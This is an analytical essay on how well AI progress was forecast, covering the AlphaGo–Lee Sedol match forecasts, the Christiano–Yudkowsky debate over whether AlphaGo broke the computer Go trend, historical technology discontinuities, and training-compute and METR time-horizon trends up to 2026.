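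Besides the projection, Brundage considered the improvements DeepMind was making and Hassabis's apparent confidence. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, but didn't give a number. The forecast was right, but the result does not confirm the hardware line, because the program that played in Seoul had new networks and different chips.

### Yudkowsky's argument about the margin

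Yudkowsky remarked that an even match on a date fixed in advance would be a coincidence, which amounts to a forecast of the score. AlphaGo's strength was changing quickly, and it would be an even match for Lee only within a narrow range of strengths, so a 3–2 result for either side would have surprised him most.

We can use Elo ratings to calculate how unlikely a close match was. If one player wins each game with probability p, the chance of a 3–2 score in either direction is 10p²(1 − p)². That is 62.5% for equal players, 33% if one leads by 200 points and 7% if one leads by 400. A forecaster who doesn't know the gap has to average over the possible gaps. If these follow a bell curve centred on zero, the overall chance of a 3–2 score is about 26% with a standard deviation of 400 points and about 18% with a standard deviation of 600.

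A close match was therefore unlikely on these assumptions, but it would not have been astonishing. The argument also depends on the date having little to do with AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind knew how fast its program was improving and may have chosen the earliest date it expected to win, which would make a fairly close match more likely. The argument also can't be used to predict the winner. In the poll of Go players, 64 of the 113 voters also expected a 5–0 or 4–1 result, but in Lee's favour.

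After AlphaGo won the first two games, Metaculus asked *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and 73 forecasters gave him a 25% chance. Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, would have given him 50% after two losses, so the forecasters had moved a long way towards thinking AlphaGo was far stronger. Lee then won the fourth game.

This loss led Yudkowsky to qualify his essay. He had treated the period in which machines and the best humans are evenly matched as very short, joking that in Go it had been "a week in late January". He now proposed that there might be a "Kasparov window", a period in which a program is partly superhuman but has flaws that a human can learn to exploit, and that this window might be wider than he had thought.

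The 4–1 score still fits his main prediction, since it was not the close result he considered most surprising, but it supports the prediction only weakly. A forecaster who gave a 3–2 score a probability of 18% gave the other scores a combined 82%. One who followed Laplace's rule and gave 3–2 a probability of one in three gave the others 67%. The result favours the first forecaster over the second by about 1.2 to 1.

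### A disputed memory

Years later, in an online debate about how predictable AI progress is, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He said he had not disagreed at the time and had bet accordingly. He used the episode to argue that even very good forecasters had failed to foresee a jump in AI. Another participant looked up the figures, 65% and 64%, and objected that much of the argument seemed to rest on a false memory. If the crowd had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the episode was a reason to trust such forecasts slightly more.

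Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, and that he remembered the superforecasters being at around 20%. He linked to one forecaster's comment, but said he might be wrong about having read it at the time. He said he would be surprised to have misremembered so badly, since he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same. His critic accepted that he may have meant a subset of forecasters, and added that a fairly large share of people on Metaculus had chosen 20%, though more than 80% of people there had gone higher.

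Surviving comments on Good Judgment Open somewhat support his account. Besides the superforecaster who went down to 5%, another was at 8%. But two comments do not establish an average, and people who disagree with the crowd have more reason to explain themselves. The dispute cannot be settled without a separate record of the superforecasters' probabilities. The crowd's figures are reliable because the sites stored them with dates.

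### Scoring forecasters on one match

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. AlphaGo won, so a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance scores (0.65 − 1)², or 0.1225. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Probability of an AlphaGo win | Brier score after the win | Brier score if Lee had won |
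|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The score of the forecaster at 20% is more than five times as bad as that of the one at 65%, which is about twelve times as bad as that of the one at 90%. These ratios exaggerate how much we learned from the match. To compare two forecasters, we can divide the probabilities they gave to what happened. The outcome favours 65% over 20% by only 3.25 to 1 (0.65 / 0.20), and 90% over 65% by less than 1.4 to 1.

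Suppose someone had equal confidence in the forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and the one who gave it 20%, and believed that one of the two probabilities was correct. After AlphaGo's win, they should be about 76% confident in the 65% forecaster. If they had trusted the 20% forecaster four times as much because of a long and accurate record, they should still trust that forecaster slightly more after the match. The win is stronger evidence against the forecaster who said 5%, because it was 13 times as likely under the 65% forecast as under the 5% one.

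All 571 people on Good Judgment Open were forecasting the same event, so despite their number, the match provides only one result for judging the crowd. It also can't identify the best individual forecaster, because someone who put AlphaGo at 100% from the first day just because they liked computers would have a perfect score of zero.

More questions would distinguish the forecasters fairly quickly. If one forecaster always said 65%, another always said 20%, and 65% was correct, it would take six or seven independent questions on average for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the first. Distinguishing a forecaster who always said 90% from one who always said 65% would take about 18 questions if 90% was correct. The questions would have to be about different events, because further questions about the same match, such as whether Lee would win a game, depend largely on the same unknown,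 the program's strength.

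## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go

Most forecasts of the Lee Sedol match relied on some idea of how fast Go programs normally improved. Afterwards, people judged how surprising AlphaGo had been by working out how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Their estimates range from almost none to more than ten years. People disagree about which earlier programs define the trend, which version of AlphaGo to compare with it, what unit to use, and how much of the gain came from bigger computers.

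### One stone a year

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compiled several records of Go programs from before AlphaGo. She concluded that the programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

Part of the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program could play teenage trainees of about 6 dan, with larger prizes for beating them at smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same for three years at another point. The handicaps were two stones apart, so even steady progress would have appeared as jumps.

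For later years, Grace used ranks from the KGS server, where a version of Zen gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. A list of other programs on a Go wiki showed about the same rate. For the 1980s and much of the 1990s, she had mostly educated guesses by people in the field. The thirty-year trend therefore combines guesses, handicap games and server ranks, and has fewer solid observations than its length suggests.

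Faster computers produced some of this progress. In the tests Grace collected, doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and further doublings added less. She thought hardware could account for about half of the trend. Her estimate fits a trend of 200 points a year if the computers running the best programs doubled in power every year. If they doubled every two years, hardware would account for only a quarter of the trend.

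AI Impacts, the project where Grace continued this research, dates the first Go program to 1968, programs better than human beginners to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman programs to 2017. Programs therefore took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability. The early dates rely on Grace's graph, so this is not an independent check, but it allows a rough comparison. Amateur 7 dan is 36 steps above 30 kyu, a beginner's rank. At one step a year, a program that started at 30 kyu in 1987 would have reached 7 dan in 2023, and the best professionals would still have been ahead of it. By that measure, AlphaGo was at least six years early. But programs may have reached beginner level before 1987. If they reached it in 1980, the same rate would have brought them to 7 dan in 2016.

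The most recent part of the record is even harder to use. Progress slowed after 2012, then sped up shortly before DeepMind's announcement. Brundage reports that Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, reached a solid 5 dan after gaining two or three dan in a few months, and that a new version of Zen was briefly in the 7-dan range, reportedly because neural networks had been added. DeepMind's chart comparing AlphaGo with other programs left out these newest versions. Someone who used the trend from 2012 to early 2015 would see AlphaGo as a large break, while someone who used the trend from late 2015 might see hardly any break, though a few months of unusually fast progress are a poor basis for a trend.

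### The claim of a decade

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed the figure to DeepMind's paper. But the common claim about a decade concerned what experts had expected rather than a measured trend. Yamashita's extrapolation had pointed to 2015.

Yudkowsky saw the result as a sign that advanced AI might arrive soon, though he had not seen Deep Blue or self-driving cars that way. The search used in chess programs works poorly for Go, and human masters rely heavily on intuition. He reasoned that if neural networks could learn something similar, human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed, and existing algorithms might already capture some of its foundations. He did not think deep learning alone would necessarily be enough.

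He also saw AlphaGo as evidence against the idea that AI always improves along a smooth exponential curve, with no sudden gains from new algorithms. He suggested that a similar jump in programming ability might be the next sign. His argument about sudden gains holds only if AlphaGo's lead was large and came mainly from its algorithms.

AlphaGo Zero made Yudkowsky more confident about "foom", his word for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he noted that within two years Go programs had gone from having no real chance against a professional to being far stronger than any human. He had expected foom to come mainly from an AI that improves itself, but now argued that simplifying a program's design could produce something similar.

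He presented this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero did not use the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and a single laboratory had developed it. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and that human-level AI would need complex combinations of many tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could influence his view.

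Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He also admitted he would not have predicted it and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

### Christiano's calculation

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how AI was likely to develop. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, expected fairly continuous progress and thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump that AlphaGo represented. (Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, did not join in the part about Go.)

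Christiano started from Grace's rate of one stone a year. He said the best programs in 2012 were at about 4 or 5 dan. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger. Christiano counted four years between them, so the trend predicted a gain of four stones. He attributed one stone of AlphaGo's gain to its greater computing power during games, which left the program roughly on trend.

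He estimated that this version was already within one or two stones of the best humans, because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. DeepMind could have closed the remaining gap with more computing power. He therefore did not consider beating the best human a big discontinuity (a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate).

But AlphaGo was still improving quickly, and Christiano thought that stopping at the Fan Hui version would understate the jump. He also considered a later program, which he called AlphaZero, although the ratings he cited were those of AlphaGo Zero. It was about eight stones stronger than the Fan Hui version, which brought the total gain to 12 or 13 stones in about five years, when the trend predicted five. Christiano estimated that the program was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend and attributed about three of those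 to computing power. He suggested that it was perhaps six years ahead, then reduced this to about five because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate gains.

Later in the conversation, he repeated the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind had counted 230 points as one stone. Christiano estimated that programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, and that the new program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 one:

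3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for hardware, made some allowance for self-play, and arrived at seven to nine years. He then added a note that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years. He agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5" and said he had also understated how much of the gap lay in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

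Part of the increase comes from using two slightly different rates. At 230 points a stone, 3,200 points equal 13.9 stones. The program is then about nine years ahead at one stone a year, compared with 11 at 200 points a year. The early record is too rough to tell these rates apart.

The choice of AlphaGo version matters more. The table applies Christiano's method to DeepMind's published ratings, starting from late 2012 and without adjusting for hardware. The last column shows how many years each version added to the lead.

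| Version | Years ahead at 200 Elo a year | Years ahead at 230 Elo a year | Years added, at 200 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master, turn of 2017 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

When Yudkowsky claimed a lead of at least a decade, in January 2016, the only public results were for AlphaGo Fan, which by this estimate was two or three years ahead. His figure fits the programs of 2017 much better. He could not have used them as evidence, but they suggest he was right to expect more than a small deviation from the trend.

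### Objections to the unit and to hindsight

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether professional Go players were close in Elo or only in stones. He was surprised by the claim that the new program had gained eight stones on AlphaGo. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee after giving him a nine-stone handicap.

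Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the effect of one stone between players around amateur dan level, and Yudkowsky accepted this. The eight-stone figure therefore did not mean that AlphaGo Zero could give AlphaGo Fan an eight-stone handicap. The two measures differ, since the handicaps that Silver reported from AlphaGo Fan to Master add up to six stones, while the ratings imply about 7.5 of Christiano's stones.

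Yudkowsky also objected that someone who knows the outcome can try several measures and keep the one that makes it look predictable. He thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan was an enormous leap for four years, whatever the number of stones. Christiano answered that the Go graph he was using predated AlphaGo, and Grace had indeed published her report in December 2013.

That is a good defence of the one-stone-a-year trend, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit AlphaGo. The defence does not cover the choices Christiano made in 2021, such as starting from 2012 and deciding how much to allow for hardware, but these do not look like an attempt to make AlphaGo seem predictable. When Christiano switched to Elo, which Yudkowsky considered the obvious measure, his estimate doubled and he accepted the higher figure.

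Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had been at 5 dan in 2012, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as fast games. Zen's record gives this some support, since it reached 5 dan in fast games about six months earlier than in slow ones. If programs were improving by one stone a year, overrating the 2012 programs by one dan would make AlphaGo's lead look a year smaller than it was.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

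Christiano's allowance of one stone for AlphaGo Fan's hardware may be too small. Brundage listed the computers behind several programs:

| Program | Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | None |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest set-up | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest set-up | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, single machine in DeepMind's comparison | 48 | 8 |
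| AlphaGo, largest set-up | 1,920 | 280 |

In its main comparison with earlier programs, DeepMind used a version of AlphaGo with eight graphics processors and a larger version spread over many machines. According to Brundage, the smallest AlphaGo would have been only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not ahead of the newest version of Zen.

The smallest AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,200, while AlphaGo Fan, the version that played Fan Hui, had 3,144. The difference is about four stones on Christiano's scale. Subtracting all four stones to allow for hardware moves AlphaGo Fan from two or three years ahead of the trend to one or two years behind it.

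That goes too far, for three reasons. A program built around neural networks probably loses a lot of strength on a single graphics processor, so the smallest set-up may underrate AlphaGo's algorithms. Earlier programs might also have gained much less from a large cluster. In one test that Grace cites, the program Pachi benefited less from extra computing power when that power was spread across machines without fast shared memory. And the earlier trend already includes decades of faster computers, so only the computing power AlphaGo had beyond the usual growth should be subtracted. The right allowance is probably between one and four stones, a range wide enough to put AlphaGo Fan ahead of the trend, on it or behind it.

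Chess records have the same problem. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against each other, moved to much faster computers, and the average program gained 120 points. Chess programs normally gained about 50 points a year, so the gain from changing computers equaled more than two years of normal progress. A new leading program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared on the list at the same time. Without other lists that had kept the same hardware, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the faster computers from that of the new program.

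Hardware explains less of the later AlphaGo versions' strength, since AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine. Its chips were still powerful compared with the computers of 2012, so Christiano was right to make some allowance for hardware. DeepMind also had much more computing power for training than earlier teams.

In 2016 Brundage could not tell how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on its human training games. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without them, which suggests that they were not essential, although it still had to play a huge number of games against itself.

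The difference in effort is at least as important. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the programs in Grace's survey. Christiano argued that DeepMind could make so much progress because so little had been invested in Go before. Brundage suggested tracking what small teams can do with modest computers separately from what large teams can do with huge ones. On that view, AlphaGo was the first observation in a new series, so it had no earlier trend to break.

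Timing also affects the size of such a jump. Brundage thought that the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one step if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, but would probably not have reached superhuman level at all if it had started 10 or 20 years earlier. Available computing power grows whether or not anyone uses it for Go, so performance in a field that has received little money for a long time can jump when a rich company takes an interest.

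Whether to make these adjustments depends on the question. Anyone predicting when a program would beat Lee Sedol needed to include hardware, money and talent, since DeepMind could use all three. To test Yudkowsky's claim about sudden gains from new algorithms, we have to remove the effects of hardware, money and talent, and nobody has done this precisely enough to say how large the algorithmic jump was.

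### The same progress on another scale

The number of years ahead also depends on the scale used for the forecast. Ed Felten, writing about chess for Princeton CITP, compared Elo with an alternative he called ExpElo, which exponentiates each player's Elo rating so that the expected score depends on the ratio between two ratings instead of their difference. Both systems predict the same results, but when a program's Elo rating rises in a straight line, its ExpElo rating rises exponentially.

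A linear series for any quantity becomes exponential when exponentiated, and taking the logarithm makes it linear again. Progress that is slowing down by one measure is always speeding up by some other measure, and Grace made a similar point in her report.

Extending the earlier trend as a straight line in Elo, or as the equivalent exponential in ExpElo, puts AlphaGo Fan 2.8 years ahead of the trend at 200 points a year. But if a forecaster had only the 2011 and 2012 ExpElo ratings and drew a straight line through them, AlphaGo Fan would appear more than 1,000 years early. A gain of 200 Elo points, one year's progress, multiplies the ExpElo rating by about 3.2, while AlphaGo Fan was roughly 1,160 Elo points above the 2012 program, which makes its ExpElo rating about 790 times as high.

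Two ratings would not rule out this straight line, but thirty years of ratings would, because the ExpElo series would obviously curve upwards. A long record therefore helps even when nobody can say which scale is right, because it shows which kind of curve has fitted each scale so far.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of human players are evenly spaced at 200 points. One of his readers objected that games only show which player is better, so any numerical measure of the difference is arbitrary. Human custom is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it doesn't settle which scale is best for predicting programs. Grace advised choosing a scale to suit the purpose. For instance, someone asking whether AI could speed up its own development should probably measure results in the same units as the inputs.

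### How common are breaks in other technologies?

Even if everyone agreed on whether AlphaGo broke the trend, Go would be only one case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and others extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships and chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. In their example, progress has been running at two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, is 600. If a new invention reaches 800, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and bigger ones large. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation.

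They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 20 discontinuities were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced these 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which put the speed of short messages about 2,085 years ahead of trend, and the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. The fall from 88 to 20 partly reflects how unclear many historical trends are.

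The choice of curve could also create or remove a discontinuity. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the sizes of earlier warships implied linear or exponential growth. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if they fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The researchers found no ten-year discontinuity for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but they had only two years of earlier contest results, which give little idea of what to expect.

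The researchers had deliberately looked for technologies likely to contain jumps. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and they describe this share as something like an upper bound for similar trends in general. The bound is loose because they studied some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps. Such discontinuities made up only 1.4% of data points but accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

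Go was not one of the 38 trends. By the same method, no single AlphaGo version would reach the ten-year threshold, since even Master added only 4.8 years. But if DeepMind had built the same programs and published nothing between 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, there would be fewer observations and a single jump of 11 years, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

Chess is a useful comparison because far more people had worked on computer chess than on computer Go. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. This fits Christiano's view that big jumps become rarer as a field attracts more people and money. He can also fairly point out that AlphaGo Fan was close to a trend that Grace had published in advance, and that its lead came partly from DeepMind's hardware and staff.

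But his explanation is harder to apply before the event. Few people were working on Go programs in 2014, but many were working on neural networks. To judge whether a jump was likely, a forecaster would have had to know which field mattered. Christiano's final estimate of ten years is also a large departure from the trend, even if DeepMind needed several versions to achieve it.

Yudkowsky can fairly conclude that a single laboratory can take a program from below the best humans to far above them in about two years, without the program redesigning itself. People who assumed that Go would stay a field for small teams were badly wrong. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs, which Yudkowsky acknowledged when he called Go a closed system. AlphaGo is therefore weaker evidence about work where feedback is slow or expensive.

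AlphaGo is weak evidence for choosing between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, because Christiano's allows jumps in small fields and Yudkowsky's allows them almost anywhere. A jump in a large, well-funded field would favour Yudkowsky more clearly. In their 2021 conversation, Christiano wanted predictions about how AI would differ from earlier technologies before it became transformative, and said that Yudkowsky did not seem to have any for the short term.

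## Current AI trends that rest on a few models

Several trends that people cited in 2026 as evidence of rapid AI progress rest on about a dozen models or fewer. It is too early to check most forecasts based on these trends, but enough time has passed to check a similar trend from 2018, which ended with AlphaGo Zero.

### OpenAI's 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the largest figure grew 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later revised to 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every 18 months, the rate OpenAI gave for Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold.

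*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used 15 systems to estimate how fast training compute was doubling. The first and last, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, are enough to reproduce OpenAI's result. Compute grew 300,000-fold between them, which is about 18.2 doublings in roughly 61 months, or one every 3.4 months.

OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. It counted the operations directly where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the processors ran at a third of full speed. Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated doubling time because the trend covers so many doublings. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time would rise only to 3.7 months.

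Which system came last mattered far more. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating its practice games. DeepMind was willing to use that much compute on Go, but other companies might not do the same for other kinds of AI.

OpenAI warned that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last, though it thought several more years were possible. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if the cost had grown tenfold a year from $5 million, a single run would have cost the full $1 trillion after a little over five years. Cheaper chips could have delayed this somewhat. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) also argued that experiments growing at this rate would become unaffordable.

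Growth slowed well before it reached that limit. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest training run by then would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite.

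### The trend with and without AlphaGo

More data from the same years would not have prevented this error. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 31 systems from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero, twice as many as OpenAI had, and found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. When they extended the series to early 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

They also analyzed unusually large models separately, starting with AlphaGo Fan in 2015. Training compute for the first seven doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5 months. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 95% of the variation. For the next 15 large models, up to early 2022, the doubling time was 8.7 months. A forecaster at the end of 2017 would have had a close fit and a narrow interval, but the doubling time over the next four years fell far outside that interval.

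Deciding which models count as unusually large also takes judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first chose them by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were well above the compute trend even among large models. Sevilla and colleagues tested how much the two programs affected the trend among models that set a compute record after 2015. Their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 months without them. However, their text gives the first figure as one year, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

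In 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, repeated the exercise with three times as much data in *Training compute of frontier AI models*. It followed models that ranked among the ten largest at release and found that growth in training compute had slowed around 2018. After that, compute grew 4.2-fold a year excluding the two AlphaGo programs, or 3.3-fold including them.

AlphaGo Zero came at the end of OpenAI's series, so it made the trend line steeper. In Epoch's series, the two programs came just before the slowdown, so they made earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. They made almost no difference over the whole period from 2010 to 2024, when Epoch's simple exponential fit gave 5.3-fold growth a year with or without them.

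| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 133-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, first seven large models | 2015–2017 | 3.0 months | 256-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, next 15 large models | 2017–2022 | 8.7 months | 7-fold |
| Epoch, ten largest models, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 7.0 months | 11-fold |
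| Epoch, ten largest models, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 18-fold |
| Epoch, largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 25-fold |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). Compute has kept growing much faster than Moore's law, as OpenAI predicted, but its doubling time since 2020 has been about one and a half times as long as OpenAI estimated.

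Epoch's 2024 data also show how much a short record widens the range of plausible rates. For notable models from 2010 to 2024, Epoch estimated growth of 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the last two of those years, the estimate was similar, at 4.4-fold, but the interval was 1.5 to 11.8. Compounded over two years, the first interval gives growth of about 14-fold to 21-fold, and the second gives about twofold to 139-fold.

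Epoch AI checked its growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and predicting the compute behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Growth of 4-fold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ operations and 5-fold gives 3 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for the actual model. But Epoch had derived those rates partly from models released after GPT-3. Using only earlier data, it found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates give GPT-4 between about 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that includes Epoch's estimate but spans a factor of nearly nine.

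### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters also want to measure what AI models can do, as well as how much compute goes into them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced a widely cited measure called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models usually finish these tasks faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work on its own for two hours.

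METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt, it relies on an estimate. Each model then tries each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time a person needs for it. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

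The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do shorter tasks.

A model that attempts each of 228 tasks eight times produces about 1,800 results. Those results all help to estimate one horizon, so they add one observation to the trend, as AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui did.

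### Three doubling times from the same models

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and tested 14 models on it. Eleven of them had been the best measured model when they came out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the record starts. The longest record also includes old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

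The last column of the table starts from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, and extends each rate for two years.

| Start of record | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in two years, new tasks | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
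| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 302-fold | 1,610 hours |

The forecasts are about two, six and 40 working weeks of 40 hours each, and the longest is 23 times the shortest. The estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon is much less uncertain, ranging from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of just over four. The choice of starting year therefore affects the forecast more than the uncertainty in measuring the latest model does.

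METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The later fit can include at most ten of the eleven leading models, because GPT-4 came out in 2023. A two-year forecast from this fit also covers a slightly longer period than the data behind it. At that range, most of the forecast error in Farmer and Lafond's formula comes from the estimated slope.

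The fastest rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR had tested fewer models on the new tasks, but it attributes the faster trend since 2023 mainly to lower estimates for early models and higher estimates for recent ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

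METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. METR found that the new software explained only a small part of the overall change. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, near the start of the shortest record, so lowering its horizon makes that record's trend steeper.

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls that early estimate speculative because it rested on only six data points. Models released during the rest of 2025 were a fair test of the suggestion, and they stayed ahead of the older trend, which is better evidence for an acceleration than the revised figures alone. The essay still forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute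 spending.

The slower trend soon looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by someone who had joined METR, calculates that the pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer already considered forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, though it could not measure it well.

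### The March correction

METR corrected a mistake in its January figures on 3 March 2026. Its software was supposed to choose the values of h and β that made a model's results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve shallower. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

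The effect was largest for the strongest models because they complete most of METR's tasks. Nearly all of their results come from tasks shorter than the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A curve that fits those results but slopes down more gently crosses 50% at a longer task. For weak models, most results come from tasks longer than the crossing point, so the penalty tended to shorten their horizons.

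The mistake therefore made progress look faster than it was, but its effect on the trend was probably small. If the correction lowers the last horizon in an 18-month record by 20% and leaves the first unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days becomes about 94 days. The correction is much more noticeable in the latest model's horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next model, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

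### How far one model's horizon can move

Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's 320 minutes had grown with doubling times of 196, 131 or 89 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached 6.9, 7.9 or 9.4 hours. It reached 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the 320-minute figure predates the correction, but it seems to support the fastest trend or an even faster one.

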